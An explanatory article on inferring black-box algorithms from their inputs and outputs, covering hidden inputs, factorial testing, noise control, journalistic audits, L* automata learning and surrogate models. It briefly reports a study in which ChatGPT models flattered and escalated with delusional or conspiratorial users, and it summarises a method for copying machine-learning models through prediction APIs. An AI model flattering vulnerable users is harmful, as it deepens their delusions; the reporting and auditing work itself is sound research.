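# Reverse Engineering Black-Box Algorithms from Inputs and Outputs, and the Problem of Hidden Inputs

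## What does it mean to reverse engineer an algorithm from the outside?

An algorithm is a series of steps that turns an input into a result. Companies and governments use algorithms to set prices, rank search results, filter reviews and score teachers, but the people affected can rarely read the code. Reverse engineering an algorithm from the outside means changing its inputs, recording its outputs, and inferring the rule that connects the two. Journalists, academics, auditors and regulators all do this, and researchers now use AI systems for it as well.

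The system being reverse engineered is a *black box*, meaning that a person can examine its inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. The problem first arose in electrical engineering, where the box was a physical, sealed box with some terminals for applying voltages and others for reading the response. Whether a system counts as a black box depends on who is examining it. A phone's spelling corrector is a black box to nearly everyone who owns a phone, but not to the engineers who wrote it. The *tester* is the outsider who tries to infer the system's rule, and the *operator* is the organisation that runs the system and decides who may test it.

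A *query* is one input sent to the system together with the output it returns. If a tester types "recieve" and the system returns "receive", that pair is one query. The tester's only evidence is a list of such pairs and whatever they already know about systems of the same kind.

### Which inputs matter, and who can see or set them

An input is *relevant* if changing it alters the output in at least some circumstances. Many inputs could be relevant to online prices. In January 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, published early findings from documents it had ordered from firms that help retailers set prices. Retailers could tailor a price to a shopper's location, demographics, browsing history, mouse movements on the page, or the goods left in an online cart. But location, for example, is a relevant input to a particular shop's prices only if changing a shopper's location would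 change the price in some cases.

A *controllable* input is one the tester can set, such as the items in the cart or the device used to order them. An *observable* input is one whose value the tester can see, whether or not the tester can change it. For example, Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, tells retailers they can target offers by the weather, which shoppers can see but not change. A *hidden* input is a relevant input whose value the tester cannot see.

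In September 2025 Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, ran five shopping tests on Instacart with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. They recruited 437 volunteers and analysed the 193 usable submissions. Within each test everyone chose the same items from the same store at the same time, yet 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. The team had recorded each shopper's age, race, gender and income, and none of these explained the differences.

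Instacart responded that it assigned customers at random to price-test groups. A shopper's group affected the price, but shoppers could not see which group they were in, so the group was a hidden input. The company ended the tests that December and repeated that the variation was random and not based on personal data, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The shopping tests are consistent with that account but could not confirm it, because a personal characteristic that the tests did not record might have produced a similar spread of prices. When identical visible inputs give different outputs, a tester knows only that the list of inputs is incomplete or that the system involves some chance.

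### Diakopoulos's account

Nicholas Diakopoulos, who researches computing and journalism, described the method for reporters in the Tow Center's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014). He defined reverse engineering as working out a system's specifications through a rigorous examination "drawing on domain knowledge, observation, and deduction".

Observation supplies the queries. Domain knowledge narrows down what to try. The possible inputs to a pricing system are endless, but someone who knows retail will think of the distance to a competitor before less plausible inputs. Deduction gets the tester from a pattern in the answers to a rule that would produce it. A *specification* here states what the system returns for each input. Diakopoulos was modest about how far this method goes, writing that if you vary the inputs enough, you can start to assemble "a theory, or at least a story" of how the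 algorithm works. He also wanted reporters to interview designers and read documents, but he thought that testing a system in use could expose side effects its designers would not have known to mention.

How well the method works depends on what the tester can see, and Diakopoulos described several situations.

- **All inputs and outputs are observable.** The usual case is an algorithm with a public API, an interface through which a tester's own program can send inputs and record what comes back.
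- **Only the outputs are observable.** News organisations used a freedom of information request to get the scores that New York City's education department had given its teachers. They did not get the data that went into the scores. Diakopoulos called this the commonest case for data journalists.
- **Inputs are partly observable but not controllable.** An algorithm may run on public data, for instance, while outsiders cannot tell which parts of the data it uses.
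- **The system sits behind an organisational barrier.** It does not face the public at all, so outsiders have trouble sending it anything. Records requests, automated collection of web pages, or volunteers who pass on what they received may still bring some outputs into view.

The list is useful but a bit untidy. An organisational barrier is a reason why a tester cannot see or set things, while the other entries describe what the tester can see. Such a barrier may well be why a journalist has only outputs. Barriers also include contracts, technical restrictions and claims of secrecy. The API case does not distinguish between seeing an input and setting it. The difference matters because weather changes with the season, so a tester who can only observe the weather may never learn which of the two affects the price.

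"All inputs observable" can only mean that every input on the tester's list is observable, and the data can't show that the list is complete. Diakopoulos put an investigation of executives' stock-trading plans under this heading because the timing and price of every trade were on file, but then noted that the plans might have depended on competitors' share prices or other things the reporters could only guess at.

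### A shop with eight prices

A small invented example makes it easier to see what a tester can and cannot get. A shop sells one product and quotes a price, in dollars, of

100 + 10F + 8MR

where F = 1 if the customer is far from a rival's shop, M = 1 if the customer is on a phone, and R = 1 if the customer has bought there before. Each is 0 otherwise. The inputs are realistic enough. Wall Street Journal reporters, whose work Diakopoulos describes, found online prices that varied with distance to a rival's store and with use of a mobile browser, and Instacart advertises offers aimed at new or existing customers.

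Three inputs with two values each give eight possible customers:

| Far from rival (F) | On a phone (M) | Returning (R) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $100 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | $100 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $100 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $108 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $110 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $110 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $110 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $118 |

Distance adds $10 regardless of the other inputs. Using a phone adds nothing for a new customer and $8 for a returning one. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Phone use still counts as a relevant input because it changes the price in half of the cases.

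Eight queries are enough to determine the full specification if the tester can set F, M and R, nothing else affects the price, and the shop does not change its rule during testing. Real investigations rarely meet all of these conditions.

### Predicting, naming the inputs, recovering the mechanism

Working out how an algorithm works can mean at least three things: predicting its output for the next customer, identifying the inputs it uses, or recovering its mechanism, meaning the actual steps that lead from input to output. A tester can predict outputs well without knowing the inputs or the mechanism, though people often assume that successful prediction reveals both.

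Suppose that, in the tester's records, every returning customer uses a phone and every new customer uses a computer. M and R then always have the same value, so MR equals M, and the formula 100 + 10F + 8M fits every recorded price exactly. The tester can predict prices perfectly for customers like these while missing one of the three inputs. The error appears only when a new customer uses a phone. If that customer lives near the rival, the formula gives $108, but the shop charges $100. Phone use has partly served as a *proxy*, a visible variable that is correlated with an input the tester has overlooked or cannot see. Journalists have made the same mistake. ProPublica, for example, reported that a political campaign was targeting emails by age and later learned that the campaign had used donation history.

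Even a tester who identifies the inputs correctly may not be able to predict the output. They might establish that distance, phone use and past custom all matter without knowing how much each one matters, or without knowing that phone use and past custom matter only in combination.

The mechanism is even harder to determine. One programmer might write the shop's formula directly, while another might store the eight prices in a table and look them up. Both programs give the same answer to every query, so queries can't distinguish them. The difference doesn't matter to a customer today, but it may matter when the shop decides to charge more. Changing the 100 in the formula raises all eight prices, while an employee editing the table can raise just one.

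A wrong account can still predict well. The classic example is Ptolemy's model of circles upon circles, which predicted the positions of the planets accurately but was false, as *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) points out in discussing AI models in brain science. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) give a modern example in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted positions in new sequences with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

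Then they checked whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They trained the network further to predict forces and ran symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the search was capable of finding it.

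This is strong evidence that a network can predict almost perfectly without capturing the mechanism in a usable form, though some of the failure may be due to a hidden input, the planet's mass. The force depends on that mass, but the mass barely affects the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun, so a record of positions carries very little information about it.

A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), found that the outcome also depends on how much history the network receives. Long histories led to a Keplerian model, based on the orbit's geometric shape. Cutting the history to two positions led to a Newtonian one, which makes sense because two successive positions give a planet's location and velocity, and Newton's laws need nothing more about its motion to give the next step. A network of this sort can therefore arrive at something like the right mechanism, but to check which model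 it had learned, the researchers had to look inside it with linear probes, which are simple readouts of its internal activity. They call prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of the world.

Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that opens the box to study how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and places behavioural methods, which an outside tester can use, alongside it in the wider effort to understand what such models do.

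However, even full access may not single out one mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Four queries cover all of XOR's behaviour. The networks were small enough for the researchers to enumerate the candidate explanations, and they found many. Different parts of the same network could each reproduce the behaviour without error, and different algorithms matched its internal states equally well under the field's own tests. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs should not expect to identify the algorithm, since people who can see every connection cannot always do so even for a tiny network.

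Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique, and that it may be enough for it to predict what the system does and show how to change it. That seems right for much outside testing. A returning customer deciding whether to order from a computer instead of a phone needs a prediction. A regulator who wants to know whether race affects a quote needs to know which inputs the system uses, but doesn't need its code. Neither learns why the operator chose the rule. In *Rage against the algorithms* (2013), a guest post on the mathbabe blog, Diakopoulos warned that "correlation does not equal intention" and that reporters would still have to ask people.

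## How should a tester vary the inputs?

The task is easiest when the tester knows every relevant input and can set each one. In the shop with eight prices, the tester knows that distance (F), phone use (M) and past custom (R) may matter, and can pose as any of the eight customers. The tester only has to decide which queries to send, but the obvious choice leads to a wrong answer.

### One input at a time, or every combination

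Most people would start from one customer and change one input at a time. Suppose the tester starts with a new customer who lives near the rival and uses a computer, so F = M = R = 0. The shop quotes $100. Moving the customer far away raises the price to $110. Changing only the device to a phone, or only the customer to a returning one, leaves the price at $100. After these four queries, the tester concludes that the price is 100 + 10F and that M and R have no effect. That formula is $8 too low for every returning customer on a phone.

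Phone use only matters for returning customers, and the tester only tried it on a new one. Suppose the tester instead starts from F = M = R = 1, where the price is $118. The price falls by $10 if the customer is closer, by $8 if they don't use a phone, and by $8 if they are new. This correctly suggests that all three inputs matter. But if the tester assumes that the effects add up, they will predict a price of 118 − 10 − 8 − 8 = $92 for a customer with none of the three, when the shop charges $100.

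Engineers have made the same mistake with expensive products. In *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*, the statistician George Box describes a test on industrial bearings in which changing the fit of the outer ring and the heat treatment of the inner ring together lengthened a bearing's life fivefold. Manufacturers had been making such bearings for decades. Box thinks they probably missed the improvement because most engineers had only ever changed one factor at a time.

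The alternative is a *full factorial design*, which covers every combination of the inputs. The statistician R. A. Fisher pioneered such designs at an English agricultural research station in the 1920s. In the shop it takes eight queries, and the interaction shows up when the tester works out the effect of the phone twice, once for each kind of customer:

- returning customers near the rival: 108 − 100 = $8
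- new customers near the rival: 100 − 100 = $0

The difference between the two, 8 − 0 = 8, is the size of the interaction. The same calculation for customers far from the rival also gives 8, so distance doesn't affect the interaction.

A tester who runs all eight queries can still go wrong by reporting only averages. On average, the four phone customers pay $109 and the four computer customers pay $105. The average effect of using a phone is therefore $4, but no customer pays exactly $4 more for using a phone.

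The full design also makes better use of each query when prices vary a little at random. The estimate of each input's average effect uses all eight prices, comparing four with the other four. A tester who changes one input at a time would need to send each of the four queries four times, 16 in all, to estimate each effect as precisely.

The drawback is that the number of combinations grows quickly as inputs are added. With n inputs of two values each, there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 8 for three inputs, 1,024 for ten, and 1,048,576 for twenty. Inputs with more than two values produce even more, because the total is the product of the number of values each input can take. Testers also can rarely send queries as fast as they like. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours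 when they tested chatbots through their public websites. At that pace, testing every combination of twenty two-valued inputs once would take almost two and a half years.

In practice, a tester picks a few inputs that might interact, tests them in every combination, and holds everything else fixed. (Finding which inputs matter in a long list requires other methods.) The write-up should include the values of the fixed inputs, because the findings may not hold at other values. Changing one input at a time is still useful for a first look, since an odd output points to the input the tester just changed.

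### Finding a cut-off by halving

F takes only two values, but the shop must have some rule for when a customer counts as far away. Suppose the rule is a cut-off in whole kilometres, somewhere from 1 to 128, and everyone at or beyond it pays the extra $10. Trying 1 km, then 2 km, and so on could take 127 queries. It is much quicker to try the middle of the range, throw away the half that the answer rules out, and repeat. If the true cut-off is 37 km, the search runs like this:

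| Query | Distance tried | Price | Cut-offs still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 km | $110 | 1–64 |
| 2 | 32 km | $100 | 33–64 |
| 3 | 48 km | $110 | 33–48 |
| 4 | 40 km | $110 | 33–40 |
| 5 | 36 km | $100 | 37–40 |
| 6 | 38 km | $110 | 37–38 |
| 7 | 37 km | $110 | 37 |

Seven queries are enough because 2⁷ = 128. Doubling the range adds only one query, so finding a cut-off among a million possible values takes 20.

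The method assumes exactly one cut-off. If the shop charged extra only between 20 and 50 km, the first query, at 64 km, would return $100. The search would then move outwards and settle on 128 km. One more query, at 128 km, would return $100 and expose the mistake, so it's worth checking both ends of the range as well as the middle.

Halving can also fail when answers vary at random. After a single misleading price, the tester discards the half that contains the true cut-off and never searches it again. Repeating each query a few times is an easy way to reduce this risk. Interactions between inputs can also hide a cut-off. Suppose the shop treats people as returning customers only after a certain number of purchases. A tester who looks for that number while using a computer will not find it, because past purchases change the price only on a phone.

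Outsiders have also located boundaries on a map, which are cut-offs in two dimensions. Uber once divided cities into areas and calculated a separate surge price, its surcharge at busy times, for each. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015), in *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, inferred the maps of these areas for nine cities and regions, including London, Paris and greater New York.

### Telling an effect from noise

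So far the shop has always given the same answer to the same query, but real systems often don't. Suppose the shop also adds $2 at random to half of its quotes. A tester sends one query from a computer and gets $100, then one from a phone and gets $102, and concludes that the shop charges phone users $2 more.

A tester can solve this by measuring how often *identical* queries disagree. In this shop, two identical queries get different prices half the time. If the tester compares phones with computers for new customers, those pairs also differ half the time, so changing the device doesn't raise the rate of disagreement. If the tester compares near customers with far ones, the prices differ every time. That is 50 percentage points above the rate for identical pairs, which is evidence that distance affects the price.

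Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, built a large study on this idea. They ran it in 2012 and 2013, published a first version in 2013, and later added results for other search engines. They wanted to know how far Google tailored its results to the person searching, and they had to rule out several other reasons why two people might see different pages:

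| Source of noise | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| The search index changes all the time | Sent each search from all accounts at the same moment |
| Data centres hold slightly different indexes | Sent all traffic to one fixed Google address |
| Results depend on the searcher's location | Searched from one block of internet addresses |
| One search affects the next | Waited 11 minutes between searches |
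| Google runs its own experiments on users | Ran a duplicate of one account as a control |

The researchers chose the 11-minute wait after a small separate experiment. Someone who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain "urban outfitters" got shops in Hawaii. The researchers ran both searches in one browser and only the second in another, and varied the wait between the two searches. After ten minutes, the first search no longer affected the results of the second.

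They then recruited 200 people with Google accounts, whose browsers each ran 80 searches through the researchers' server. The server also sent each search at the same time from two fresh accounts with almost no history. The two fresh accounts sometimes got different results, and the researchers used how often this happened as the noise level. The real users' results differed from a fresh account's more often than that, by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Bing, with 100 users, the difference was 15.8 points.

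To find out which inputs were responsible, Hannák and colleagues created accounts that differed in a single feature. To test gender, they used one male account, one "other" account and two female accounts, the second of which was the duplicate. Each account made 120 searches a day for 30 days. On Google, only being logged in and the computer's location had a measurable effect. Browser, operating system, age, gender and the account's past searches and clicks had no effect that the researchers could distinguish from noise.

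Some of their figures show why the duplicates and the simultaneous searches were necessary. They measured the overlap between two pages of results on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same results). Pages that Google served to different US states at the same moment scored 0.91 on average, and pages for the same account on consecutive days scored about 0.9. A tester who searched from Massachusetts on Monday and California on Tuesday would therefore have found a difference even if location had no effect. In a pilot test, two identical browsers got almost the same results (0.998) but often in a different order, which a tester without a duplicate might have mistaken for personalisation.

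However, this design varied one input at a time, so it would have missed anything that affected results only in combination with another input, such as age for people in one particular state. The choice was understandable, because covering every combination of the five browsers, four operating systems, ten locations, three genders and six ages would have taken 3,600 accounts.

A single duplicate account is also less reliable when the operator sorts accounts into lasting groups, as Instacart said it did with its shoppers. The two identical accounts may land in the same group by chance and agree every day, while the account under test is in another group and differs every day. Repeating the test with the same accounts will not reveal this, however long it runs. Using several duplicates, or rotating the queries among accounts, makes a misleading result less likely. Wang and colleagues repeated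 every query five times and spread the repeats over a pool of accounts.

Testers should also check that the system received the input they set. Hannák and colleagues rented 22 machines in an Amazon data centre in Virginia and found that nine were getting links to British websites, apparently because Google had placed them in the UK. The researchers had set the machines' true location, but the relevant input was the location Google inferred, and they stopped using the machines.

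Groundwork Collaborative and its partners dealt with a similar worry about location in their Instacart tests. Most of their volunteers joined by video call from around the country, so the team gathered one group in a conference room about a mile from a Washington store. The price differences looked the same there, so the shoppers' locations probably did not cause them. The team also had volunteers choose in-store pick-up where possible, so that delivery would not affect the prices.

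Repeating a test over days averages out short-lived noise, but over months the rule itself may change. Diakopoulos said in the interview *How to watchdog algorithms* that algorithms "can change on a dime". In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. When they retested the model under the same version name two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. Findings of this kind, including those about Google in 2012, therefore need to state when the tests were run.

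### Three investigations by journalists

Diakopoulos's own test of autocomplete, the feature that suggests how to finish a search, is close to the ideal case. Google and Microsoft had said publicly that they filtered out pornographic suggestions, so he knew which input to vary. As he reported in Slate's *Sex, Violence, and Autocomplete Algorithms* (2013), he collected 110 sex-related words from academic and slang sources, sent them to Google and Bing automatically, and noted which ones produced no suggestions.

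He then sent the words again with "child" in front. This amounts to a small factorial design, with each word tried with and without the prefix on both search engines. Both engines filtered more strictly with the prefix, so the effect of a word depended on the word before it. But some combinations still produced suggestions related to child sexual abuse material, which neither company wanted to show. Google acknowledged that it sometimes missed things.

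The choice of output mattered as much as the choice of inputs. Counting the words without suggestions made Google look stricter than Bing, but Bing often kept the word and removed only the offensive suggestions, or treated the word as a typing error and suggested something harmless. A count of blocked words misses both responses. An empty list is also only indirect evidence of a block, since a rare word might have no suggestions because few people search for it. A control list of rare but innocent words would help distinguish the two explanations.

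The Daily Beast's *The Apple 'Kill List'* (2013) describes how Michael Keller's team tested which misspelled words an iPhone would not correct. The team first tried two misspellings of each of roughly 250,000 words and recorded whether the phone's spell checker suggested the right word. They then tried 12 more misspellings of each of the about 20,000 words that looked suspicious, and put a word on the final list only if all 14 attempts failed. Testing in two stages took around 740,000 queries, whereas trying 14 misspellings of every word would have taken 3.5 million. The team used phones with factory settings because a spell checker can learn from its owner's typing.

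More than 14,000 words failed every time. Most were technical or rare, but they included "abortion", "rape", "bullet" and "suicide". One innocent explanation is that the phone had room only for common words, but The Daily Beast pointed out that it corrected "abomasum" and "pigsticker". It also noted that an older version of the software had fixed many of the missing words, though this comparison is weaker because it involved autocorrect, not the spell checker. The test showed fairly well which words the phone failed to correct but could not show why, and Apple declined to comment.

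According to Diakopoulos's Tow Center report, Keller first tried an easier method, using an API on the iPhone to find the words that went uncorrected. Then he noticed that the phone corrected some of those words when he typed them by hand. He had to start again with simulated iPhones, programmed to type each word and tap on it as a person would.

The Wall Street Journal had no API to use when it investigated online prices in 2012. Its reporters visited shopping sites through proxy servers, which made their computers appear to be in different places, and built browsing profiles for several types of customer. They first looked for sites where an item's price varied by location more than chance would explain, then wrote custom code to examine each of those sites in detail. At Staples, the office supplies chain, the input most strongly correlated with price was the distance to a rival's store,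 which explained about 90 percent of the pricing pattern, according to Diakopoulos.

This is strong evidence that location affected the price, because the reporters set the location themselves. The evidence about distance is less direct. Changing a customer's distance from a rival's shop also changes the neighbourhood, and with it the local income, housing density and distance to the nearest Staples. A tester could separate the effects of distance and income by comparing places that are equally far from a rival but differ in income, and then places with similar incomes at different distances. The choice of places was limited because proxy servers aren't available everywhere and often aren't in residential areas. The remaining 10 percent may reflect other inputs, or price experiments that Staples was running at the time.

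### Testing the channel people use

Keller's false start shows the risk of testing through an API. An API is fast and cheap, and often lets the tester set more inputs, but ordinary users see the output of an app or a website, where the operator may have changed it again. Diakopoulos found such differences in autocomplete. Google's API returned 20 suggestions while its website showed four or ten, and Bing's returned 12 while its website showed eight. He left out of his story anything that a user would never have seen. Hannák and colleagues avoided search APIs for the same reason.

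The problem is at least as serious with chatbots. Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, both through the API and through the public website. Their software waited until every session was ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Repeated answers were also more consistent through the API, where they matched in correctness 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% on the websites. A tester who measures noise through the API will therefore underestimate the noise on the website.

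The average gap was 3.4 points, but some gaps were much larger. In a test of common-sense reasoning, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on the website than through the API. In a test for social bias, it scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). Someone who used the API results to choose between the two would have picked the worse one for website users.

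A tester cannot simply correct for the difference between the API and the website. Wang and colleagues added to their API queries the hidden instructions that chatbot websites are thought to use, as far as these are public. The typical gap in accuracy, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Kirgis and colleagues found that the direction of the difference also varies between models. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and other harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website. Neither team could confirm that the API and the website ran exactly the same model, so a difference in models might account for part of the gap. This uncertainty makes the gap harder to explain, but it doesn't affect a tester who only wants to know how the website behaves.

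Testing the public channel takes more work than using an API. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, research assistants copied and pasted every message in the 56 conversations by hand. A reasonable compromise is to run many inputs through an API first, then confirm the interesting results on the channel people use. But this catches only false alarms. Keller could find these by retyping words that the API had left uncorrected, but his list did not include words that the API corrected and the phone did not. He could find those only by running the full dictionary through the simulated phones.

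## How do the answers become a description of the system?

After querying the system, a tester has a list of inputs and outputs but still needs a rule that would produce the outputs from the inputs. They can assume a formula and solve for its unknown constants, build a model with memory by adding one state at a time, or fit a simpler model that only approximates the system. All of these methods depend on assumptions about the system, and a wrong assumption can produce a neat but false description.

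### Solving for an assumed formula

Suppose a courier's fee depends on a parcel's distance and weight, and the tester assumes it has the form

fee = a + b × km + c × kg

This formula is *linear*, meaning that each extra kilometre adds the same amount whatever the distance or weight, and so does each extra kilogram. The tester needs to find three numbers: the fixed charge a (the *intercept*), the rate per kilometre b and the rate per kilogram c. Three queries are enough:

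| Distance | Weight | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 5 kg | $5 |
| 10 km | 5 kg | $9 |
| 2 km | 15 kg | $7 |

The first two parcels differ by 8 km and $4, so the courier charges 50 cents per kilometre. The first and third differ by 10 kg and $2, so it charges 20 cents per kilogram. Subtracting $1 for distance and $1 for weight from the first fee leaves a fixed charge of $3.

A linear formula with d inputs and an intercept has d + 1 unknown numbers, and d + 1 suitable queries determine them if the answers contain no noise. Some sets of queries don't determine them. Suppose the tester had sent parcels of 2 km and 5 kg, 4 km and 10 kg, and 6 km and 15 kg. The fees would be $5, $7 and $9. The true formula fits these fees, but so do $3 plus $1 per kilometre with no charge for weight, and $3 plus 40 cents per kilogram with no charge for distance. Because distance and weight rose in proportion, the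 tester can't separate their effects, and more parcels with the same ratio of distance to weight won't help.

Noise makes the spacing of the queries important. If the courier happened to add $2 to the second fee, the estimated rate would be 25 cents per kilometre too high, because the error is spread over 8 km. With parcels only 1 km apart, the estimate would be $2 per kilometre too high. Wide spacing reduces this error, but a wide gap is also more likely to contain a cut-off, and then the formula is no longer linear.

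Some linear formula will fit any three fees from suitable queries, so a fourth query is needed to test whether the assumed form is right. The fitted formula gives $11 for a parcel of 10 km and 15 kg, so a fee of $13 would mean that the form is wrong, perhaps because distance and weight interact.

The shop with eight prices shows what happens without this check. A linear formula for its three inputs has four unknowns. The four one-at-a-time queries gave 100 + 10F, which fits all four answers perfectly but is wrong for returning customers on phones. A formula that allows every interaction has eight unknowns and needs all eight queries. A middle course is to assume that inputs interact only in pairs. With twenty two-valued inputs, a linear formula has 21 unknowns, a formula with pairs has 211, and a formula with every interaction has 1,048,576.

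The same algebra works on some machine-learning systems. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) began with logistic regression, a common model that calculates a linear score s and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Anyone who receives p can calculate s = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each answer gives one linear equation. The researchers trained models on a range of data sets and recovered every two-class model with d + 1 queries, which was 41 on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

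The attack depended on getting precise probabilities. When a service returned only its decision, such as "approve" or "reject", Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries for some types of model. The attack also depended on the model's form. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, so its output usually stays the same when an input changes slightly, and there are no equations to solve. The researchers instead used the confidence score to identify the path an input had taken through the tree, and varied each input to find where the path changed. On the commercial service BigML, they used their own credit-scoring tree as a stand-in for a victim's and copied it exactly with 1,150 queries.

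### Learning a machine with memory

A formula like the courier's can describe a system only if the same input always gets the same answer. In many systems, the answer also depends on earlier inputs. A tester who doesn't keep track of those may think the answers are random or depend on a hidden input.

A standard model of such a system is the *finite-state machine*. At any moment it is in one of a fixed number of states, and each input moves it to a next state, which may be the same one. Dana Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, introduced L*, an algorithm that works out such a machine from two kinds of question:

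- A *membership query* is an ordinary query whose input is a whole sequence, and whose answer is yes or no.
- An *equivalence query* proposes a complete machine. The reply is either that the machine is correct or a *counterexample*, a sequence for which the machine gives the wrong answer.

Suppose a shop gives a discount on every second visit. If v stands for one visit with a purchase, vv is a history of two visits. The yes-or-no question is whether a customer with a given history would get a discount on the next visit. To answer it, the tester opens a new account, makes the visits in the history, and checks the price on the visit after that.

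L* records the answers in a table. It starts with a customer who has never visited, for whom the answer is no. Then it tries one visit more, and the answer is yes. No history in the table has that answer yet, so the table is not *closed*: a visit leads to a state that the table doesn't contain. L* adds v as a new state and tries one visit more again:

| Visits so far | Discount on next visit? | State |
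|---|---|---|
| none | no | A |
| v | yes | B |
| vv | no | A again |

The table is now closed. One visit moves the customer from A to B, and the next moves them back. L* proposes this two-state machine in an equivalence query, and the reply confirms that it is correct. L* has used three membership queries.

A shop that gives a discount on every *third* visit is harder. The answer is no for a new customer and also no after one visit, so L* sees a single state and proposes a machine that never gives a discount. The counterexample is vv, since a customer with two visits gets a discount on the next. L* adds vv and its shorter beginnings to the table. The histories "none" and v now have the same answer, but one more visit leads to "no" from the first and "yes" from the second, so they can't be the same state. The table is not *consistent*, and L* adds a column to separate them:

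| Visits so far | Discount on next visit? | Discount on the visit after next? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| v | no | yes |
| vv | yes | no |
| vvv | no | no |

There are three different rows, and vvv has the same row as "none", so we can correctly conclude that the machine has three states in a loop.

The survey *Model Learning* (2019) reports that L* needs at most n equivalence queries for a system with n states. The number of membership queries grows at worst in proportion to the product of n², the number of possible inputs, and the length of the longest counterexample. Doubling the number of states can quadruple that number, but L* still needs far fewer queries than trying every sequence would. Researchers have used learned machines to find security flaws in implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

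No shop will answer an equivalence query, so the usual substitute is to test the proposed machine on many sequences and look for a disagreement. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) proves that if every counterexample is genuine, L* always finishes, and its machine never has more states than the smallest correct one. But the machine is certain to be correct only if the reply to an equivalence query is never a mistaken "yes". If the shop's answers are free of noise, tests on random sequences produce only genuine counterexamples, but they can still lead to a mistaken "yes". A tester using them might therefore miss a state but will not invent one. In the every-third-visit shop, someone who only tried accounts with no visits or one visit would conclude that the shop never gives a discount.

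L* also needs a way to return the system to its starting state. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Automata, experiments with*, notes that experiments using several separate sequences usually assume that the experimenter can reset the machine or has more than one copy. In the shop, opening a new account works as a reset unless the shop recognises the customer's payment card and continues the old count.

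### Fitting a surrogate model

Often the tester can't guess the system's form, or the true rule is too complicated to be useful. The tester can then describe the black box with a *surrogate model*, which is a simpler model fitted to the black box's answers. For example, a short formula or a small decision tree might describe a large neural network.

*Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate reproduces the black box's outputs on inputs the tester did not use to fit it. Because fidelity measures agreement with the system rather than with the truth, a good surrogate for a diagnostic system should also reproduce its wrong diagnoses. The review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) points out that an explanation with low fidelity doesn't reflect the model's behaviour and so has little use.

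For numerical outputs, a common measure is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average output)

An R² of 1 means that the surrogate makes no errors, and 0 means that it does no better than always giving the average output. A negative R² means that it does worse than that. In the shop with eight prices, the formula 100 + 10F has an R² of 1 on the four queries that produced it. The other four customers pay $108, $110, $110 and $118, and the formula is $8 too low for two of them. The squared errors add up to 128 and the squared differences from these customers' average price add up to 59, so R² = 1 − 128/59, or about −1.17.

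If the tester uses all eight prices, the best linear surrogate is 98 + 10F + 4M + 4R. Its R² over those prices is 0.89, but it is wrong by $2 for every customer, and it gives phone use an effect for new customers that the shop's rule doesn't have. A high R² can hide the kind of error a tester is looking for, so it's worth also reporting the largest errors and the customers they affect.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs the tester checks. Tramèr and colleagues tested their copies against the originals on realistic data and on inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of possibilities. One copy of a neural network, made with 1,112 queries, agreed with the original on 98.2% of the realistic inputs but 94.3% of the evenly drawn ones. The first figure is more relevant to predicting ordinary cases, and the second to finding strange behaviour.

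A description can be valid near one case without being valid everywhere. The shop's prices are exactly 100 + 10F + 8M for returning customers and 100 + 10F for new ones. Each formula is a perfect *local* description, but they differ in the phone term, 8M, so neither is a *global* description of the shop. A returning customer who wants to know why they paid $108 needs only the first formula, but a regulator who applied it to everyone would be wrong about a quarter of customers.

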